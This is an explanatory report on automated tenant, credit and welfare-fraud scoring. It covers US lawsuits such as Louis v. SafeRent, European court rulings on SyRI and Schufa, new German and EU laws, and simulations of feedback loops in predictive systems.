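The main national protection is a notice. According to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a credit report must tell her so and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. She can then find an error she might never have looked for. But correcting it can take weeks, and an employer or landlord has little reason to wait.

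## Lawsuits and landlord studies: tenant scores

Most American landlords buy a tenant screening report to check applicants, who often pay for it through a fee. *Which Information Matters?* (Wonyoung So, 2022) cites an estimate that about 2,000 companies sell these reports. Some reports only list records, while others add a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Evidence about the scores comes mainly from lawsuits, an experiment with landlords and figures that vendors publish to attract customers.

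### What a report contains

A typical tenant screening report combines an applicant's credit history with records of eviction cases and criminal charges, but it rarely shows whether she paid her rent. The CFPB cites industry estimates that the credit reporting system holds rent payments for only 1.7% to 2.3% of American renters. An unpaid phone bill can therefore count against an applicant even if she has paid her rent on time for decades, and her report may not show those payments.

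The eviction records come from county courts. No national database exists, so data brokers copy the records from each court and sell them to screening companies, which must work out which ones belong to the applicant. If a company matches records by name alone, one Maria Garcia can end up with another's eviction. Dates of birth or past addresses would distinguish most people who share a name, but only if the record includes them. In 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that name-only matching is illegal, as RISMedia (2021) reported. The opinion relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible.

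Even a record that belongs to the right person can mislead. Landlords file many eviction cases to collect overdue rent and never carry out the eviction. In Washington, DC, only 5.5% of the evictions filed in 2018 went ahead, according to research that So cites. Many of the other tenants probably owed rent, but a landlord reading about a filing may assume the tenant had to be removed. Some of So's 25 sample reports lacked the fields a reader would need to tell whether that happened.

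In 2022 the CFPB analysed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant reports. Over 16,000 were about incorrect information, and another 4,500 were about trouble getting errors fixed. Some renters who disputed an error found it again in a later report. Like the complaints about credit bureaus, these cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

### How records become a recommendation

TechEquity (2024) surveyed 400 landlords in California and found that almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. One of the best-documented scores is the SafeRent Score, because applicants sued the company that sells it. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the federal judge in the case, Kelley (2023), summarized the applicants' account of how the score works.

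The score runs from 200 to 800. It combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history, weighting each by how well it predicts whether a tenant will keep to a lease. The landlord chooses a minimum score and can set a range for accepting applicants with conditions, such as a larger deposit. The software compares the applicant's score with these thresholds and returns "accept", "decline" or a conditional answer. Landlords can also vary the minimum with the number of empty apartments, so they might accept someone for a half-empty building whom they would refuse for a full one.

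Landlords cannot change the formula, and SafeRent does not disclose the weights to them or to applicants. A landlord who sets the minimum score at 500 therefore doesn't know whether an old credit card debt lowers an applicant's score by 10 points or 100.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in her fifties, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the building, refused her because her SafeRent Score was below its minimum.

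*Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that Louis appealed with references from two landlords showing she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. Louis was caring for her granddaughter and had already given notice on her old home. Her son eventually found her an apartment that cost $200 a month more and was in an area with a high crime rate.

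A different management company rejected Monica Douglas, another Black woman with a voucher, after a SafeRent screening, but accepted her after a housing group helped her appeal. Metropolitan's refusal to hear appeals therefore looks like its own policy rather than a limit of the software.

Louis, Douglas and a local agency sued in May 2022. They argued that the score ignored vouchers, even though a voucher guarantees the landlord much of the rent, and that it counted debts unrelated to renting. They also said that relying on credit data disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. US fair housing law can prohibit a practice that disproportionately excludes these groups, even if nobody intended it to.

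SafeRent Solutions (2022) replied that it only supplied information and that landlords made the decisions. It pointed out that federal housing guidance allows credit checks on subsidised tenants, and that voucher holders still have to pay the rest of the rent. It also objected that the applicants had no figures on whom landlords had refused. The last objection has some force. Because all voucher holders have low incomes, the racial gap in their SafeRent Scores could be much smaller than the national gap in credit scores.

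In July 2023 Kelley allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On that assumption, SafeRent effectively controlled the rental decision, because it alone determined how the score worked and landlords relied on the result. Kelley also did not hold it against the applicants that they didn't know the score's weights, since SafeRent kept them secret. The Justice Department (2023) had supported the applicants' view that fair housing law covers screening companies. Kelley dismissed the applicants' separate consumer protection claims against SafeRent because the applicants had not described egregious conduct.

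The parties settled, and Kelley gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the applicants' lawyers, Cohen Milstein. For five years, the company will not give landlords scores, or recommendations based on them, for applicants with vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no publicly funded voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, an outside body acceptable to the applicants must validate it.

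The settlement does not establish how the model behaved, because the case ended before a trial could test the formula or compare scores by race. SafeRent admitted no fault, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes and Directing Notice of Settlement* (2024) specified that nobody could use the settlement as evidence of wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more.

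### Whether the vendor or the landlord decides

The defence that the vendor only advises has since succeeded in a case about CrimSAFE, a criminal-record filter that SafeRent sold under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, could live with her. CrimSAFE found a criminal record, and the property manager, WinnResidential, refused him. It took Arroyo eight months to learn that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in another state. She got the charge dropped, and 14 months after refusing Mikhail, WinnResidential let him move in.

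After a ten-day trial, a judge found that CoreLogic had not made the housing unavailable. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that finding in February 2026 (*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*). WinnResidential had chosen which offences mattered and how far back to look. It had also hidden the details from staff at the building because it feared their commissions would influence their decisions. CrimSAFE's message included instructions for the landlord to verify the record and apply its own policy.

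WinnResidential, however, had told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. If the vendor and the landlord each leave the judgement to the other, perhaps nobody will ask whether a shoplifting charge is a good reason to keep a disabled man from living with his mother.

The appeal court also held that fair housing law exempts no type of company, so a vendor is liable if it directly causes a discriminatory refusal. A scoring vendor could still do that, because SafeRent decided how much each part of an applicant's history counted, whereas CrimSAFE applied criteria that the landlord had picked. But a landlord still sets the minimum score, and vendors now know that letting customers choose settings and reminding them to check the record can help in court.

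### How landlords read the reports

So's experiment tested how landlords use the information they receive about applicants. Its participants were 209 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, who said they were landlords. Each judged 25 invented applicants, all with "fair" credit, for a total of 5,225 decisions. Five applicants had no record, ten had an eviction record and ten had a criminal record. Some landlords learned only that a record existed, some saw its details, and some saw a risk score of low, mid or high and could click to see the details.

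So reports the results as odds, which convert into these acceptance rates:

| Applicant's record | Told only that a record exists | Details, no score | Score, details one click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction filed, dismissed or settled | 74% | 74% | 65% |
| Eviction ordered by a court | 73% | 68% | 42% |

Landlords who could see that a court had dismissed an eviction case accepted the tenant about as often as landlords who knew only that there was a record. Landlords who saw case details also made no statistically significant distinction between tenants with only a filing and those with an eviction order. About half of the landlords who explained their approach said they had a blanket policy on eviction records.

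According to So, landlords show "automation bias", meaning that they follow a score instead of using the details. The results support this only in part. The scores in the experiment were sensible summaries, with "mid" for a filing and "high" for an order, and landlords who saw them distinguished between the two far better than landlords who saw only the details. The scores also made landlords harsher towards tenants with either record. The experiment included no misleading scores, so it cannot show whether landlords would notice one.

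The decisions were also hypothetical, and 87% of the participants managed ten or fewer homes. Large companies rely more on formal rules and software, so they may follow scores more closely. The participants accepted 42% of the applicants with an eviction order and a "high" risk score, so they did not follow scores blindly, although the National Consumer Law Center (2025) says that landlords often do.

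### Whether the scores predict anything

At least one vendor has published evidence that tenant scores are predictive, so the National Consumer Law Center goes too far when it also says there is none. The credit bureau TransUnion (2016) compared evictions with its ResidentScore at nearly 200 properties. The expected losses in the last column are based on its estimate that an eviction costs $3,500 on average.

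| ResidentScore | Evicted | Expected loss per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 350–449 | 12.3% | $431 |
| 450–499 | 9.4% | $329 |
| 500–549 | 5.8% | $203 |
| 550–649 | 1.3% | $46 |
| 650–749 | 0.3% | $11 |
| 750–850 | 0.2% | $7 |

Tenants in the lowest band were about 60 times as likely to be evicted as those in the highest, yet almost 88% of them were not evicted. If the applicants a landlord turns away resemble those tenants, refusing everyone below 450 would have a false discovery rate of about 88%, meaning that about 88% of those refused would not have been evicted. Refusing a low scorer can still make commercial sense when someone with a score of 700 wants the same apartment, because it costs the landlord nothing and saves about $420 on average. When nobody else has applied, a month without rent would usually cost more than the risk of accepting the low scorer.

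Past evictions are informative in the same limited way. They appeared in the records of 21.7% of evicted residents and 5.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4. TransUnion later estimated in *Property Managers Gain Greater Predictive Power to Help Further Decrease Future Evictions* that about 4% of rentals end in eviction. At that base rate, a tenant with a past eviction would have about a 14% chance of being evicted again. A landlord who rejected everyone with a past eviction would still miss 78% of the tenants who were later evicted.

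These are the seller's own figures, and they cover only people whom a landlord had accepted. They measure evictions, which depend partly on the landlord's patience, and don't show how reliably tenants pay rent. A newer version of the score, from 2019, predicts whether a tenant will be evicted or leave owing money within 12 months. Inman (2019) reported a risk of almost 29% for scores below 520 and under 3% for scores above about 600. TransUnion did not disclose which variables it used.

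None of the figures are for voucher holders, the group in Louis's case. A model that ignores vouchers could overestimate voucher holders' risk, much as a lending model without data on sex overestimated women's risk in the study by Coots and colleagues. It could also be roughly right, if people on very low incomes often miss even their small share of the rent. SafeRent could find out by comparing its scores with the rent voucher holders later paid.

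### What landlords want and what new laws require

Landlords buy scores partly to avoid evictions, but in interviews cited by So, they also wanted someone else to make the decision because screening takes time and money. Large owners may live far from their buildings, and WinnResidential's worry about commissions shows why a company might not trust its own staff to choose. As in lending, a fixed rule also leaves less room for personal prejudice.

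Applicants have much less information. Gold (2025), in *Asymmetrical Tenancies*, notes that they cannot look up a landlord's history in similar depth, and that competition for affordable homes leaves them too weak to demand it. A Colorado act signed in June, the General Assembly's *Tenant Data Information* (2026), requires rental applications from January 2027 to state what data the landlord will seek, which factors will count and which screening company the landlord uses. That should help people check their records before they pay a fee, but the act requires only a general description of the factors, so the weights and the minimum score can stay secret.

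Another Colorado law deals with the complaint in Louis's case. Applicants there can submit a portable screening report, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Residential Tenant Screening* (2025) lets those with a housing subsidy leave out their credit history and score. A federal bill introduced in July 2025 would ban credit reports from all tenant screening, but it has made no progress, according to the tracking site congress.wiki (2025).

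The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) recommends that landlords let people explain bad records when they apply, since most applicants lack the time or money to appeal after a refusal. If Metropolitan had done this, Louis could have sent her references before it ran the score, but they would have helped only if Metropolitan had been willing to overrule the score.

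## Court rulings and laws: explanation, appeal and limits on use

Mary Louis's case against SafeRent settled before anyone outside the company learned how much an old debt lowered a score. European judges have ruled on this kind of secrecy several times since 2020. Their judgments show how much a court can force a scorer to reveal, how long that takes, and how little the person who sued may gain.

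### SyRI and the right to privacy

SyRI was a legal framework and computer system that let Dutch public bodies pool their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Participating bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, first agreed on a risk model. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced people's names with codes, combined the files and ran the model. It then restored the names in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them further using a method it kept secret.

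The result was a "risk report" on a person, which the participants could use for up to 20 months. Nobody had to tell the person that the report existed. The Hague District Court (2020), which heard a challenge by civil rights groups and a trade union, found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not use.

During the case the state disclosed that each risk indicator earned points, that rarer indicators earned more, and that it took no action against people who scored below a cut-off. One indicator was having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time, which might be a sign of hidden assets. But rarity doesn't make an indicator good evidence of fraud. If 1% of honest claimants and 1% of fraudsters have several garages, having them doesn't make fraud more likely. The state said it had verified its indicators in practice, but gave the judges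 no way to check.

The state refused to disclose SyRI's model, arguing that people could then adjust their conduct. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state called it a simple decision tree that compared facts. The judges could not tell who was right. For this case, they accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning, but they noted that the law would have allowed it.

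In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But without knowing how SyRI selected people, the judges could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate, and they did not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants argued that searching only these districts would turn up more irregularities in them and so confirm their bad reputation. The court did not consider this use unlawful in itself, but it could not rule out bias against poor people or migrants.

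The state therefore lost largely because of its secrecy. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated or that its flags were often wrong, so the judgment is weak evidence about how the model behaved. The judgment is also narrow, because the judges stated that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a more transparent system might survive a similar challenge.

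The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, which had apparently never found much fraud. Rotterdam kept using its own model until 2021, and Amsterdam was consulting on another, Smart Check, that autumn. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* argues that the win was hollow because the government was meanwhile pursuing a law, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", that would let public bodies and private parties analyse even more data.

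### When a score is itself the decision

In July 2018 a German woman, whom the courts call OQ, asked TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the credit agency Schufa gave her a score of 85.96%, and the bank refused the loan. If that figure is her chance of repaying, her risk of default was about 14%. Yet her file showed no payment problems. TeamBank used a Schufa scorecard specific to this type of loan, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans.

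OQ asked how Schufa had reached the figure. Schufa described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse sided with Schufa. OQ sued the regulator in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. If Schufa made no decisions, Article 22 did not apply to it.

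In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The judges held that when a lender relies on a score that heavily, calculating the score is itself the decision. Otherwise, Schufa would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. CoreLogic won its American case partly because the property manager had chosen CrimSAFE's criteria, whereas Schufa set its own.

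A score that counts as a decision is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must at least let the person give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

### What an explanation must contain

The same court ruled on what an explanation must contain after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling him how far different data would have changed the result may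 help.

The credit score example used earlier shows why. A woman with an old default and a credit card at its limit scored 580. She could act on being told that the bank's minimum was 600 and that paying down her card would raise her score to 620, but she could do very little with the formula −3.47 + 1.39 + 0.69. Giving her the useful explanation may require information from two companies, since the agency knows the formula and the bank knows the minimum.

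The court ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. No EU country may have a blanket rule denying access when a trade secret is at stake. This would make it much harder for a company to withhold its model even from judges, as the Dutch state did with SyRI. Governments have more room to withhold information because the GDPR lets national laws restrict the right of access for purposes such as taxation and social security.

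All this applies only if a decision was automated, and German courts have disagreed about when that is the case. In April 2025 LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held that a credit agency must explain how much weight each input had and could not refuse by citing trade secrecy. It added that a person left feeling powerless by opaque scoring might be owed damages. That same month LG München II (2025), another regional court, dismissed a similar claim, finding no automated decision and accepting the trade secrecy defence. OLG München, an appeal court, then indicated in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) that it would not stop a score unless the claimant showed that a decision rested mainly on it. That is hard for a customer to show because she does not know what else the bank considered.

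OQ eventually won on 19 November 2025, when the Wiesbaden court ruled that Schufa must tell her which data had produced her score, rank them by influence and explain how changes would have altered the result. Schufa could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court left the regulator to decide how to enforce the ruling, and allowed an appeal. By then, more than seven years had passed since the bank refused her the loan, and Schufa said it had erased the score long before.

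### Schufa's new score and Germany's new law

Schufa changed its scoring before most customers could benefit from these rulings. Its old scores used more than 250 criteria, according to a conference talk by Blasek (2025). It introduced a replacement in March 2026, as IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports. Schufa says the new score uses 12 criteria, each worth a set number of points, and runs from 100 to 999. Consumers and companies see the same number. The rulings probably encouraged this change, but they cannot be its only cause, because Schufa says its transparency drive began in 2022, a year before it lost in the EU court.

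Customers can add up the new SCHUFA score themselves, as in a points scheme, but it is still a risk model, and they may object to what it counts. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, describes complaints that advice centres received between March and May. One man with over €300,000 in cash and no debts scored 695 and felt wronged. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and some felt pressed to stay with their provider. Several people still could not find out why their rating had dropped. The centres chose these cases because they were striking, so they do not show how common such problems are.

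Germany has also passed a scoring law, section 37a of its data protection act, which was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) starts by using the exception for decisions authorised by law. OQ's victory had put the legality of German credit scoring in doubt, and the new law makes it legal again on certain conditions:

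- A score may not use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health.
- Nobody may use the score for another purpose, which is a direct ban on one form of scope creep.
- Anyone who asks must be told which data and criteria went into her score, which of them mattered most, what the score means and who received it.
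- She can contest a decision based on the score, give her side and have a person decide.

The list of forbidden data will be easier to enforce than the purpose behind it. The new Schufa score uses the age of a customer's oldest credit card, and one customer complained that he would need to have held a card for over 15 years. A 22-year-old would have needed to get one by the age of seven. Card age is therefore a proxy for the customer's age, though it may also reflect experience with credit. Leaving out sex can also disadvantage women. Coots and colleagues found that an American lender's model that left it out overestimated women's risk.

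Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's lobby group, objects to the complete ban on address data. It argues that the ban harms established fraud prevention methods, and that the EU court's ruling concerned only scores from outside agencies, not those companies calculate themselves. The second point is a fair reading of the ruling, but a customer rejected because of her street is no better off if the shop calculated the score itself.

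### What the EU's ban on social scoring covers

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

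Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which do not bind courts, a welfare agency would break the law if it estimated the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. The guidelines allow ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial data. The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, the division of roles that Schufa had tried to rely on.

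The table gives one interpretation of how the ban would apply if each system were running in the EU today. No court has decided these cases.

| System | Inside the ban? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rongcheng's points scheme | Probably not | Staff added up points under fixed rules, without AI |
| China's list of court debtors | No | It involves no score |
| Robodebt and MiDAS | Probably not | They applied fixed rules to income records |
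| Dutch childcare benefit model | Possibly | It raised scores for a trait that did not decide entitlement |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Possibly | It used relationships and remarks on appearance to choose whom to investigate |
| Ordinary credit score | Usually not | It uses repayment records to decide on loans |
| Tenant score built on credit data | Unclear | Data from lending decide who gets a home, but both involve paying bills |

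The Chinese city schemes that inspired talk of such a ban would mostly escape it, because the Act covers only AI. Rongcheng's scheme would be more likely to fall under the ban if a learned model did the same job, since losing a loan looks both unrelated to littering and disproportionate to it. The ban also comes surprisingly close to covering European welfare offices. Whether it does depends on the words "unrelated" and "unjustified", and an agency will always have some statistical reason for including a feature.

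Most systems that assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits, if they are not banned, fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI. Those rules require record-keeping, human oversight and checks on training data. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules apply, people in the EU who want to challenge a score will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

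### American notices, disputes and disparate impact

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation require lenders to give rejected applicants the main specific reasons for the decision, even if they don't ask. Saying that an applicant's score was too low is not enough. Lenders that used a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

These notices reach far more people than a European right that each customer must invoke, but they contain less. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and the lender doesn't have to say what would have changed the decision. Landlords have to disclose even less. They must name the company that supplied the report, but they don't have to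 explain why they refused.

The notice is meant to lead to a dispute, which a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. The bureau must delete or correct anything it cannot verify, so a lender's silence counts in the consumer's favour. But she can dispute only facts. If her card really was at its limit, she cannot ask the bureau to reconsider whether that should lower her score by 40 points.

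An applicant who thinks the formula itself is unfair to her group must rely on disparate impact, the rule against unintentional discrimination that Louis used. She must first show that the practice causes a disparity, which is difficult when the score is secret. The company can then justify the practice as serving a legitimate need, and she can respond that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need equally well.

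In 2026 the doctrine has stronger legal support in housing than in lending. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, so a tenant can still bring one even if the government opposes the doctrine. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, and lenders have treated the doctrine as law largely because of the regulation. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to avoid the doctrine as far as they legally could, and both the CFPB and the housing department have since set out to remove it from their regulations. A rejected tenant therefore has a stronger claim than a borrower rejected by the same formula, but neither can count on federal agencies to bring the claim for them.

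### How well appeals work

Appeals about facts can often succeed when people have help. In the FTC's study of credit reports, an assistant helped participants, and roughly four in five of those who had something to dispute won at least part of their dispute. However, none of them was waiting for a decision on a rental application.

Few figures exist for people without help. The German government told members of parliament that it had no information on how many entries at credit agencies were wrong or unlawful (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026). Many Germans apparently never requested the free copy of their data they were entitled to. People cannot appeal against an error they don't know about, so a low number of appeals is not evidence that a system is accurate.

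A high success rate on appeal is also ambiguous, because people who appeal tend to have the best evidence and the most time. Their results cannot be applied to everyone else. Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings is more informative because it also covered people who had never objected.

The outcome often depends on who has to prove what. A US credit bureau must delete an entry that the lender will not confirm. HMRC made parents prove that they still lived in Britain, and the Munich appeal court requires claimants to prove what happened inside a bank. In one complaint that vzbv collected, a man wanted Schufa to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. Schufa would do so only if he paid for an official certificate, and it did not tell him where it had got the wrong date. The organisation that holds a record can usually trace its origin more easily than the person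 it describes, which is a good reason to give the organisation the burden of proof, except for information that only the individual has, such as a change in her working hours.

Even a successful appeal may come too late. Carmen Arroyo's son waited 14 months for a home, and OQ waited seven years for an explanation of a refused loan. Both refusals stood in the meantime. HMRC's new practice of asking before it stops payments may help claimants more than a faster appeal would, because a wrongly flagged family can keep its income throughout.

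### Whether human reviewers correct scores

The GDPR and the German law both provide for a person who can intervene, and agencies often cite this person as proof that a score does not determine the decision. The evidence on what these people do is mixed. Landlords in So's experiment were harsher when they saw a risk score, but child welfare workers in Wildeman's study rarely changed a decision to match one. In Michigan, fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee had some involvement.

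In the Court of Justice of the European Union's Schufa ruling, the banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. Their staff may have stopped thinking, or they may have found the scores reliable. A high rate of agreement between people and scores doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, an agency would have to show its reviewers some scores that it knew to be wrong and count how many they caught.

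Reviewers are more likely to help if they can get information that the model did not have. A clerk who sees only the score and the file that produced it can do little more than agree or guess. Dutch officials were in this position when they could not see why an application had scored high. Louis's references from past landlords could have helped a reviewer, but the company managing the building would not let them override her score. Someone also has to be able to check the reviewers. The Dutch state pointed out that SyRI's analysts removed false positives, but The Hague District Court gave this little weight because the final selection was as secret as the model.

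### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy, which Cnaf has also used, is that people who know the indicators will change their behaviour, but sometimes the agency wants them to. If two claimants learn that SyRI looks for couples registered at separate addresses and then admit that they live together, the state recovers its money without an investigation. Disclosure does harm when someone can change the indicator and continue the fraud, for instance by putting his garages in a cousin's name. That is a reason to withhold particular indicators, but it does not explain why the state kept the whole model from three judges or from parliament.

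Companies argue instead that a competitor could copy a formula that took decades of data to build. The EU court's solution is to let a judge or regulator see the secret, which protects that investment and still allows an independent check of an individual case. But this helps one applicant at a time, and only after she goes to a court or regulator. Anyone can test a published model, including on behalf of people who never complained, as La Quadrature du Net did with the French family benefits code.

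SCHUFA has published the points behind its new score, which will test the argument for secrecy. If publishing them lets risky borrowers disguise themselves, lenders that use the score should see more defaults than it predicts. Loans made since March 2026 will begin to show whether this is happening.

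## Models and simulations: how scoring changes the data it learns from

Banks that use SCHUFA's new score will learn which accepted applicants repay, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which an institution learns the outcome only for people it chose to investigate, lend to or house, who are not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

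An error in a welfare claim exists whether or not anyone checks for it, but a loan that a bank never made has no repayment record, a difference that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also notes. Courts have the same problem as banks, since a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have returned for trial, as Liu and colleagues explain. A welfare office can fill the gaps in its data by checking more people, but a bank would have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, and a court would have to release some defendants it would otherwise detain.

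### How two identical groups come to look different

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. Last year the welfare office checked 600 people in A and 300 in B, and found 60 and 30 errors. It now trains a model on everyone's records and labels the claims it never checked as correct. The model estimates a risk of 0.6% for A and 0.3% for B, so A looks twice as risky.

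The office has 900 checks to allocate this year:

| Rule for allocating checks | Checks in A and B | Errors it expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the model's estimates | 600 and 300 | 60 and 30 |
| All to the group with the higher estimate | 900 and 0 | 90 and 0 |
| In proportion to errors found per check | 450 and 450 | 45 and 45 |

Under the first rule, each year's results appear to confirm the model. Under the second, B disappears from the new data. The third rule treats both groups equally because errors per check are 10% in each.

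The false difference comes entirely from assuming that unchecked claims are correct. The allocation rule then determines whether the difference persists or becomes total. The third rule also assumes something, that the people checked resemble the rest of their group. If the office had checked people in B only after strong tip-offs, it might have found 60 errors in 300 checks, and B would have looked twice as risky as A. Rotterdam's training data had this flaw and contained far too many rule-breakers.

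Chance can also mislead the office. With 300 random checks in B, it could easily find 24 errors (8%) instead of 30 (10%). If it then sent every check to the group that looked riskier, it would never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

### Runaway feedback

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when such a rule runs for a long time in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. It models the software as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

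When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the likely range of that level depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn started with the 60 and 30 errors from our example, the share of checks sent to A would probably settle between 57% and 76%. It would almost never settle at an even split, however long the model ran.

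When the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every visit, even if the rates are 10% and 11%, but this can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal records and the police never delete any, the 10% area's records must grow about a thousandfold before the 11% area has twice as many, and a police force would have replaced its software long before then.

The loop runs faster if the system discards old records, as many do. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Eventually every patrol went to the area with more drug use, although that area's proportionate share was 56.7%.

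Reports from residents weaken the loop because they also come from areas with no patrol. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the researchers' formula gives the second area 53.6% of visits, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. Reports cannot remove the loop entirely, as the researchers emphasise, but in this case very little of it is left.

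Their remedy is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often the police go there. In our welfare example, A received two thirds of the checks, so the office would discard two thirds of A's 60 recorded errors and one third of B's 30, leaving 20 in each group. The method works if officers and residents record crime at its true rate, an assumption the researchers call generous.

The results show that the loop is possible but not how often it occurs, because the researchers did not follow a real police force. At least the first half of the loop occurred at Rotterdam's welfare office, where an earlier version of the model had selected some of the people whose data the city used to train a later version. But journalists tested only the last version, so their tests cannot show whether investigations became more concentrated from one version to the next.

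### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed predictions that change the outcome itself. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. The model's performative risk is its average error on that population:

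PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the population that this one produced, so a bank with a stable model has no reason to retrain it.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to an invented bank. If the bank charged everyone the same interest rate, 40% of one group and 60% of another would miss a payment. Instead, it sets rates by predicted risk. Each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the true risk by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

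| Model | Share predicted to miss a payment | Share who then miss one |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% and 60% | 37.5% and 62.5% |
| Stable model | 36.7% and 63.3% | 36.7% and 63.3% |
| Optimal model | 30% and 70% | 35% and 65% |

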